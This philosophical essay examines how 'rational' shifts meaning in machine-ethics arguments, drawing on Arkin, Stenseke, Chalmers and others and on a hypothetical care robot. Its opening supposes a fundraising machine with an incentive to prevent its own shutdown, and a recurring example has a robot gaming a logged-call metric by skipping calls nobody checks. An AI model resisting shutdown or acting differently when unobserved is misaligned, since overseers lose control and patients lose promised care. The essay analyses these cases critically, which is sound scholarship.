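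To establish it, one would have to show that the systems' goals reach far enough into the future and that nothing else in them outweighs the advantage. Suppose the charity's machine raises €1,000 a day and its owners plan to switch it off at midnight. If its score is today's income, the shutdown doesn't lower it. But if its score is the income it raises over the next ten years, the shutdown lowers it by about €3.65 million, so the machine has a strong incentive to prevent the shutdown unless the score also penalises it for doing so.

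### "Machines have no emotions, so they are more moral than people"

1. Machines have no emotions.
2. So they are more rational than people. *(Nothing clouds their judgement.)*
3. More rational beings are more moral. *(They respond better to moral reasons.)*
4. So machines are more moral than people.

The closest serious argument is about war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, predicts that armed robots will be able to behave more ethically than human soldiers, though not perfectly. He argues that robots needn't shoot first to protect themselves, may have better sensors, and can be designed without anger and fear. They also needn't suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner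 in 1988.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by unnecessarily kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low anger. But the same was true of those who had seen heavy combat, so anger may not account for the whole difference.

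Arkin doesn't call robots more rational, and he claims less for them than the popular argument does. In a note to another essay, he explains that he uses "autonomy" as roboticists do, without implying free will or moral agency.

The popular argument goes wrong between its second and third premises, because a clear head helps with immoral aims as much as with moral ones. Arkin reproduces a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war. Some are emotional, such as revenge. Others are that the killing furthers the war strategically, provides loot, or removes people who might become fighters later. A calm commander could act on any of these. Arkin believes such thinking is alien to AI and likely to remain so. That is plausible for revenge, but working out whether an action furthers a war is ordinary means-end reasoning, which AI engineers try to build. If a robot doesn't kill civilians when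 doing so would help win the war, this will be mainly because somebody built the laws of war into it, as Arkin proposes, rather than because it lacks anger.

Removing emotions can also remove restraint. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* quotes the military writer P. W. Singer as saying that, to a robot, firing a missile at a tank is the same as firing it at an eighty-year-old grandmother. Arkin seems to see the problem. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he explains that he and a colleague gave their military software a mathematical model of guilt. If an attack does unexpectedly heavy damage, the model changes the robot's behaviour so that this is less likely to happen again. He also hopes to give compassion and remorse to robots that look after children and old people.

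A better version of the argument leaves out the word "rational". Its premises are that anger and fear cause some violations of the laws of war, that robots would not commit those, and that they would not commit enough others to cancel the gain. The last premise is the difficult one, and only tests of actual robots could establish it. Suppose a force of soldiers would commit 100 violations, 60 of them out of anger or fear. Robots would avoid those 60, but they might mistake farmers for fighters, or carry out an unlawful order that would have sickened a soldier. They would do better than the soldiers only if such weaknesses added fewer than 60 violations.

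Brożek and Janik (2019), in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, start from much the same contrast but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that Kantian and utilitarian theories describe agents so idealised that no human can be one, though a machine can come closer. Yet they deny that existing machines are moral agents, partly because emotions don't drive what machines do. A machine that acted on abstract rules would not fit into a real community's moral practices, which depend on culture and intuition.

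Machines may well come closer to these ideals in some respects, since a program can apply a principle without getting tired or favouring friends. But Kant's ideal agent also holds itself to the moral law, and a program that checks maxims for contradictions may not hold itself to anything. The ideal utilitarian knows the consequences of every option, which machines can't know either. So Brożek and Janik are right about consistency and impariality, but it is doubtful that their claim extends much further. They also contradict Arkin less directly than it might seem, because a robot could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do without being a moral agent.

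### "A superintelligent machine would be good"

1. A superintelligent machine would be supremely rational. *(It would be extremely good at reaching its goals.)*
2. Supremely rational beings know what is right. *(They recognise every moral reason.)*
3. Rational beings who know what is right do it. *(They live by the moral law.)*
4. So a superintelligent machine would do what is right.

Few people today defend all of this. Hooker's claim that truly autonomous machines are ethical comes close, though it relies more on autonomy than on intelligence. Wilks describes an older, related belief of Leibniz's that the right calculations could settle every question, in ethics as well as mathematics.

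"Rational" changes meaning twice here, from skill to moral knowledge and then from knowledge to motivation. Müller and Cannon found a similar shift in the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, so both sides make this mistake. Even the first premise can be safely assumed only if "superintelligent" means little more than "extremely good at reaching goals". Guan objects to such definitions because good results don't always come from intelligence. For example, someone can make a fortune from rising house prices without having foreseen the rise.

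If "rational" means "skilled at reaching goals" throughout the argument, the conclusion is only that a superintelligent machine would be very good at doing right if that were its goal. A more interesting version uses "rational" to mean "responsive to moral reasons" throughout. A being that fully recognised moral reasons and always acted on them would do what is right, almost by definition, so this version depends on whether a superintelligent machine would be such a being.

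To defend the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally, someone would have to establish the three conditions that Häggström named: moral truths exist, enough intelligence finds them, and finding them motivates the machine to act on them. If each condition had a 70% probability and the three were independent, the probability of all three being true would be about 34%. Experiments could help test the last two. If models became more capable without any further training in good behaviour, and were then more willing to give up a reward for a moral reason, that would be some evidence for the argument.

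### "Machines only calculate, so they cannot be moral"

1. Morality requires reason. *(A moral agent must respond to moral reasons.)*
2. Machines only calculate. *(Everything they do consists of operations on symbols or numbers.)*
3. Calculation is not reason. *(Someone adding up a bill is not deliberating about what to do.)*
4. So no machine can be moral.

Both "calculate" and "reason" change meaning here. The second premise describes the machinery, while the third compares two things a person might be doing. A computer running a chess program does arithmetic, but the program's moves are still attacks and defences.

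The third premise also fits badly with the best-known moral theories. Wilks points out that the Kantian and consequentialist traditions both appeal to calculation, logical or arithmetical, although nobody carries out these calculations or puts real values on the outcomes. He also cites psychologists' findings that people rarely reason by anything like deduction and mostly use rules of thumb and individual cases. So if "reason" meant explicit deduction, most people would fail to meet the first premise most of the time.

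Philosophers who reject artificial moral agents usually have something more specific in mind than calculation. Semler lists several who think that machines lack consciousness and that moral agency requires it. Himma, for example, ties deliberation and understanding to consciousness. Their reasoning suggests a version of the argument in which no term changes meaning: responding to moral reasons requires consciousness, no computation can produce consciousness, and machines only compute.

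A defender of this argument must show both that acting for reasons requires consciousness and that computation can't produce consciousness. Defending the first claim means answering Semler, who argues that acting for reasons takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these needn't feel like anything. Her example is Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything to her. One could reply that Kaitlyn is conscious in general, even if this belief is not a conscious experience. Defending the second claim takes a reason that doesn't also rule out consciousness in brains. Without one, the argument excludes only unconscious machines.

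Semler also mentions a requirement that researchers can test, which is that someone who really has concepts should be able to recombine them. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A machine that judges it wrong to deceive a patient and kind to phone the patient's daughter should be able to consider whether it is wrong to deceive the daughter. A machine could pass or fail this test regardless of how its circuits work.

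### Rival theories or different meanings?

One might object that Hume and Kant meant the same thing by "reason", the ability to work out what to do, and disagreed about how much it can achieve. Two doctors can likewise disagree about the cause of a disease while meaning the same thing by its name. If the other senses are related in the same way, the arguments above rest on disputed theories, not on a change in the meaning of a word.

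Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to check whether a dispute is only about a word. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes "round" the squirrel. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but is never behind it. Everyone agrees about this, so the dispute is only about the word "round". To test a less obvious case, Chalmers bans the disputed word and its close synonyms and asks whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. One can also replace the word with a numbered term for each party's definition, such as "rational₁" and "rational₂", and ask what they still disagree about.

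Suppose an economist says that the charity's machine isn't rational, because it gains nothing from its work, and an engineer says that it is, because it raises so much money. If they describe the machine without using the word "rational", they will agree that it raises money effectively and keeps none of it. Unless they disagree about something else, such as how to predict what the machine will do, they no longer have a dispute, so the objection fails in this case.

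A Humean and a Kantian who argue about the promised call disagree about more than the word "rational". Suppose that the robot cares only about its chores. Let "rational₁" mean taking effective means to what one wants and "rational₂" mean acting only on principles one could will as universal laws. They may agree that the robot is rational₁ but not rational₂ if it skips the call. The Kantian will still insist that the robot ought to make the call regardless of what it wants, and the Humean will deny that reason could demand this. They also disagree about whether recognising such a demand could by itself move the robot to act. The objection is therefore right about Hume and Kant.

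If we banned "ought" and "reason" as well, the two might be unable to say what they disagreed about. Chalmers doesn't think this would make their dispute verbal. Some concepts may be too basic to explain in simpler terms, and he suggests that the moral "ought" is one of them. He calls disputes over such concepts *bedrock* disputes. He admits he has no conclusive argument against people who doubt that any concepts are more basic than others, but the test is useful even if they are right.

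The four arguments still fail despite this objection, because an argument that shifts between rival theories of a single thing goes wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer shows that a robot is rational by Hume's standard and concludes that it will keep its promises, because Kant held that rational beings are bound to. The engineer has used one theory to decide that the robot is rational and another to decide what follows from that. If Hume is right about reason, the robot can be rational without being bound to keep promises, and if Kant is right, the engineer hasn't yet shown that the robot is fully rational.

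Chalmers points out that agreement can also be merely verbal. The economist and the Kantian might both agree that a moral agent has to be rational. If they had to restate this without the word "rational", the economist would say that a moral agent must look after its own interest, and the Kantian would say that it must be able to act against that interest.

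## Working across philosophy, economics and computer science

When people agree on the word "rational" but mean different things by it, the confusion does little harm in a seminar, but it can do more in a team building a care robot, because someone has to write the program. If an economist, an engineer and a philosopher all sign a plan for a "rational" robot without defining the word, the robot will probably be rational in the engineer's sense.

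Stenseke traces much of the confusion in machine ethics to the disciplines' different aims. Philosophers ask what machines ought to do, and may work for years on a machine that nobody can build. Computer scientists find out what machines can do, so they may build one without anyone having shown that it is needed. Stenseke would like each side to limit the other, with philosophers asking which kinds of morality are feasible and engineers asking whether a feasible machine is worth having.

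### How one discipline takes over

Working together doesn't guarantee this, because one discipline's standards and assumptions can come to dominate a joint project. Stenseke, following Brister, calls this problem *disciplinary capture*. It can happen unintentionally, for example when a team adopts the standards of whoever produces the first results.

When engineers dominate, the team risks *computational simplification*, replacing a rich moral idea with something a program can count or maximise. Suppose the hospital wants a trustworthy robot, and the engineers define trustworthiness as the percentage of logged calls that the robot makes. The robot could then score 100% while skipping every unlogged call. Stenseke thinks computer science is prone to this because it usually produces working systems and experiments on them, and companies can sell the systems. The philosopher may end up writing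 a few pages on the robot's consequences, without anyone having had to justify building it.

An economist could similarly capture the project by asking the patient what she would pay for the call and comparing that with the value of the chores. The figure might be useful, but it leaves out the robot's promise.

When philosophers dominate, one risk is *conceptual obfuscation*, the use of concepts that engineers can't turn into instructions. A philosopher might insist that the robot grasp the promise as its own commitment. The engineer will ask what the robot would then do differently, and if the philosopher can't say, the engineer has nothing to program or test.

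The other risk is *moral gatekeeping*, or arguing that a machine can't be moral because it lacks some feature that nobody can compute. Schönecker's argument that computers can't act from duty because they have no feelings has this form. The label is a little unfair, since such an argument may be sound. If moral agency requires consciousness and computers can't be conscious, philosophers are right to say so. Philosophers capture the project only if their colleagues have to accept this conclusion without a proper defence of it, or if it stops the team from asking how to make the robot reliable.

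### Do rules and utilities suit code?

Stenseke supports the charge of computational simplification with a figure from a survey. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified attempts to build ethical machines by the moral theory behind them. Stenseke reports that 28 of 50 rest on deontology (acting by rules or duties), consequentialism (acting for the best outcome) or a combination of the two. The survey's own table in fact lists 32:

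| Theory behind the machine | Number |
|---|---|
| Deontology alone | 15 |
| Consequentialism alone | 9 |
| Only these two, combined | 8 |
| Other mixtures | 4 |
| Particularism alone (judging case by case) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| Left to the user | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

Stenseke says this is no coincidence. Programs are full of instructions of the form "if X, do Y", which look like moral rules, and many AI methods maximise a number, which looks like maximising good outcomes. The survey also records which techniques each machine uses, and these mostly match the machine's moral theory. At least 11 of the 15 deontological machines use some kind of logic or rule-based reasoning, and 6 of the 9 consequentialist ones use optimisation or reinforcement learning.

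The sample is biased towards his explanation, though. Tolmeijer and colleagues covered only machines with an explicit moral theory programmed into them, and they finished before language models became common. Machines that learned morals from examples were therefore less likely to be included.

Writing down a moral rule is also easier than getting a machine to follow it sensibly. "Keep your promises" is a short rule, but it has exceptions, such as when a machine has made a promise to one patient and another has fallen. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that each exception makes the rule longer, and the machine must also recognise when an exception applies. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) rejects the idea that following rules is simple.

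Consequentialism is also hard to implement in a computer. A computer can easily maximise a number, but it is hard to find a number that represents people's welfare. Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) that today's AI can be argued to be utilitarian by design, because it maximises an objective function. But utilitarianism requires maximising well-being in particular. A program that maximises the number of cat photographs it labels correctly isn't utilitarian, because that number doesn't measure anyone's well-being. It is also a mistake to call every maximiser selfish, since the number it maximises need not represent its own interests.

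Stenseke and others have since built small learning agents based on virtue ethics. So how well a theory fits code may explain which theories engineers tried first, but it is weaker evidence about which ones they could build.

### Ten topics for a team to settle

Stenseke's remedy is a table of ten topics on which team members state their assumptions before they start. He takes the idea from Baalen and Boon, who observe that experts hardly notice how their discipline shapes their work. The topics are consciousness, autonomy, rationality, normative ethics (what is morally good), metaethics (the nature of moral judgement and how to evaluate morality), implementation, technology, the aim of the research, its justification, and how realistic the machine is. Each topic has one or more questions and sample answers.

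Here is how three members of the care robot's team might fill in the rationality row and the rows that depend on it:

| Topic | Economist | Engineer | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Has consistent preferences | Chooses actions that raise its score | Recognises normative reasons and acts on them |
| Autonomy | Makes its own choices between options | Works a night shift unsupervised | Can hold itself to a promise |
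| Normative ethics | Satisfy the patients' preferences | Whatever the hospital puts into the score | A promise is a reason to call |
| Implementation | Program in the preferences | Learn from patients' ratings | Start with a rule about promises and learn the exceptions |
| Metaethics: how to evaluate it | Do its choices fit together? | How high does it score? | Does it still call when nobody checks? |
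| How realistic it is | Feasible now | Feasible now | Feasible in a simple form |

All three could have agreed to the original plan, but only the philosopher's column rules out a robot that skips the promised call because nobody will find out. After comparing their answers, the team could agree on a joint entry, such as "The robot must be good at reaching its goals, but must treat a promise as a reason to call even when calling lowers its score." Other rows would then have to change. The engineer couldn't train the robot on ratings alone, because patients can't mark it down for a missed call they never hear about, and the tests would have to include evenings when no log is kept.

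The rationality row needs some changes before a team uses it. Its question, what sort of rationality is "sufficient/necessary" for morality, combines two questions. The sample answers are instrumental rationality, human-like rationality, Hobbesian empiricism and Kantian rationalism. "Human-like" is not very specific, since Hume and Kant were both describing human reason. The philosopher on the team would also find no entry for responding to reasons.

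"Hobbesian" is the slip for "Humean" mentioned earlier, and it could mislead a real project. A team that took it literally would look for the robot's self-interest, whereas a team that had Hume in mind would ask what the robot should desire, which could be the patient's good. He makes a similar slip when he describes AI's rational agent as self-interested. Both slips occur in a paper about this very confusion, so a busy project team could certainly make the same mistake.

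Stenseke accepts that filling in the table won't settle every dispute. The economist may still want to treat the promise as one more preference, and the philosopher may still object. He also doesn't report trying the table with a real team, so its benefits are plausible but untested.

### Changing the question

Floridi and Sanders offered an earlier remedy in 2004. They proposed that anyone calling something an agent should first state the *level of abstraction*, meaning which of its features they are observing. Suppose the care robot speaks more softly to patients who have complained about noise. A nurse who observes only its behaviour will say that it adapts. An engineer who can also read its learning program sees one fixed procedure running throughout, and may say that the robot's rules have not changed. Both can be right because they describe the robot at different levels of abstraction.

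Floridi and Sanders analyse agents at a level that leaves out mental states, which leads them to what *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) quotes as a "mind-less morality". According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, Floridi and Sanders count any agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A robot that skipped the promised call would be accountable because it was the source of the wrong, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states.

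Stating the level could end the argument between the nurse and the engineer. It helps less with moral agency, because people can choose the level that gives the answer they want. The nurse's level is good enough for predicting phone calls, but anyone who uses it to decide whether to blame the robot has to explain why mental states don't matter to blame, which the two sides already disagreed about.

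Behdadi and Munthe would drop the theoretical debate about the conditions for moral agency. They find it so confused that it is often unclear whether opponents are discussing the same thing. They would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had suggested that the concept of moral agency might be inadequate for machines and that a new one might be needed.

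The hospital's practical questions include whether the robot may make promises to patients, and who should apologise to the daughter if it breaks one. The staff can discuss these without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent, but they do need to know whether it keeps promises when nobody checks before they let it make any, and what it can understand before they blame it. The proposal works best if the hospital sets aside the label "moral agent" and keeps asking about particular abilities.

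Stenseke's thesis takes a similar approach. He admits that his views on whether machines can be rational, autonomous and conscious have been "consistently inconsistent", and recommends starting from a practice instead of a moral theory. Designers would pick an area where handing decisions to a machine is justified, study the norms people already follow there, and work out which abilities a machine needs to meet them. If no feasible machine has those abilities, the designers should look for another solution. One of his examples is a companion robot for the elderly, which could follow the norms of good care.

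For the promised call, this approach would start with what good nurses do on a busy evening. Perhaps they ask a colleague to phone, or tell the patient that the call will be late. The robot would then need a way to hand over a call, and the colleague would need a list of calls still to make, so that a missed call would no longer go unnoticed. The team might never have thought of this if it had started by asking whether the robot should be Kantian.

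But a practice can be bad. If the nurses on a ward routinely skip promised calls, a robot that copies them will skip them too. Stenseke recognises a related danger, since societies have refused to treat slaves and women as moral agents even though they clearly had the capacities for moral agency. Designers therefore need a way to criticise a practice as well as describe it, which requires part of the moral theory they had hoped to postpone.

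### The same trouble with "alignment"

A similar problem arises with the term "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Vishwanath and Slavkovik note that people often use it interchangeably with "machine ethics". On their account, machine ethicists mostly draw on moral philosophy and try to build ethical principles into a machine. Alignment researchers more often look for values that people share, for instance by collecting human feedback on a model's answers. A robot that patients liked might count as aligned without having any ethical principle about promises.

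Even alignment researchers use the word "alignment" in different ways. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines subfields that share the term but differ in motivation and scope. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that it can mean alignment with a particular user or with society's values, and recommends a standard taxonomy. The difference matters for the care robot, whose patient wants her daughter called while the hospital may want the chores done.

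*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) lists what papers on the subject tend to leave unclear, and the list would make a good supplement to Stenseke's table. If a manufacturer announced that its robot was "aligned with patients' values", the hospital could ask:

- *Which behaviour?* Making promised calls.
- *Which moral concept?* Keeping one's word.
- *How do you measure it?* By the share of promised calls made.
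- *Whose values?* Those of the patients on this ward, including the ones who rarely complain.
- *How far does the claim extend?* To evenings when nobody is checking, if the manufacturer has tested those.

Another way to get a clear criterion is to stipulate one. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a field in which researchers typically fix a set of norms and can then call behaviour "moral" if it complies with them. This makes it easy to tell whether a machine passes, but a precise definition can still pick out the wrong behaviour. If the norm is "never miss a logged call", the robot that skips unlogged calls passes.

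### Evidence of harm

The evidence that ambiguity does harm is mostly examples. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that recent work often starts from a thin sense of agency, the ability to act in the world, and then treats AI systems as human-like moral agents. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite a complaint about Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgements. Its makers said they relied on John Rawls's theory, but the critics object that the makers left out what he meant by "justice".

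In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make the strongest accusation, which is that some polysemy in talk about AI is strategic. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is usually innocent. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from the richer meaning and can retreat to the narrower one if challenged, whether or not the speaker planned this. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, despite its title. A manufacturer could similarly advertise a "rational" care robot and, after the robot missed a call, explain that "rational" only meant that it maximised its score.

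LaCroix and colleagues argue that such language feeds hype, misleads policymakers and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. This is plausible, and their examples show that the ambiguity is common. But LaCroix and colleagues don't measure how the wording affected what people believed or did. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that groups of researchers in machine ethics hardly communicate with one another, but this might be because the groups use different methods, in which case sharing definitions wouldn't change it.

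Researchers could get better evidence by telling some hospital managers that a robot is "a rational agent" and others that the same robot "chooses actions that raise its score", then asking whether it would make a promised call that nobody could check. If the managers who read "rational agent" were more likely to expect the call, the word "rational" would have misled them. To test Stenseke's table, researchers could have some teams fill it in before designing a robot and see whether their robots met the hospital's needs more often than other teams' robots.

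### When several meanings are useful

Some ambiguity helps research. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "reward". Behaviourist psychologists studied how rewards shape what animals learn, and their work influenced reinforcement learning algorithms. Neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of certain dopamine-releasing brain cells, which seems to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. If computer scientists had avoided the word because a program can't enjoy anything, the connection might have been harder to see.

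Stenseke also sees benefits in disagreement between disciplines, because no single approach covers all the values and methods that matter. A standard definition of "rational" could be a form of disciplinary capture. If everyone had to use the engineer's sense, a philosopher who asked whether the robot's goal was worth pursuing would seem to be changing the subject. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) says such terms have no universally correct definition, and recommends that researchers discuss their jargon at the start of a project. It gives the example of "tool", which a social scientist can use to mean a method or an approach.

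A shared word can help or mislead, depending on how people use it. Neuroscientists who borrowed an idea about rewards from computer science could check it against recordings from brain cells, and they didn't have to assume that a program enjoys its rewards. But a team that calls its robot "rational" because it finishes its chores, and trusts it to keep promises for the same reason, hasn't checked whether the robot keeps promises.
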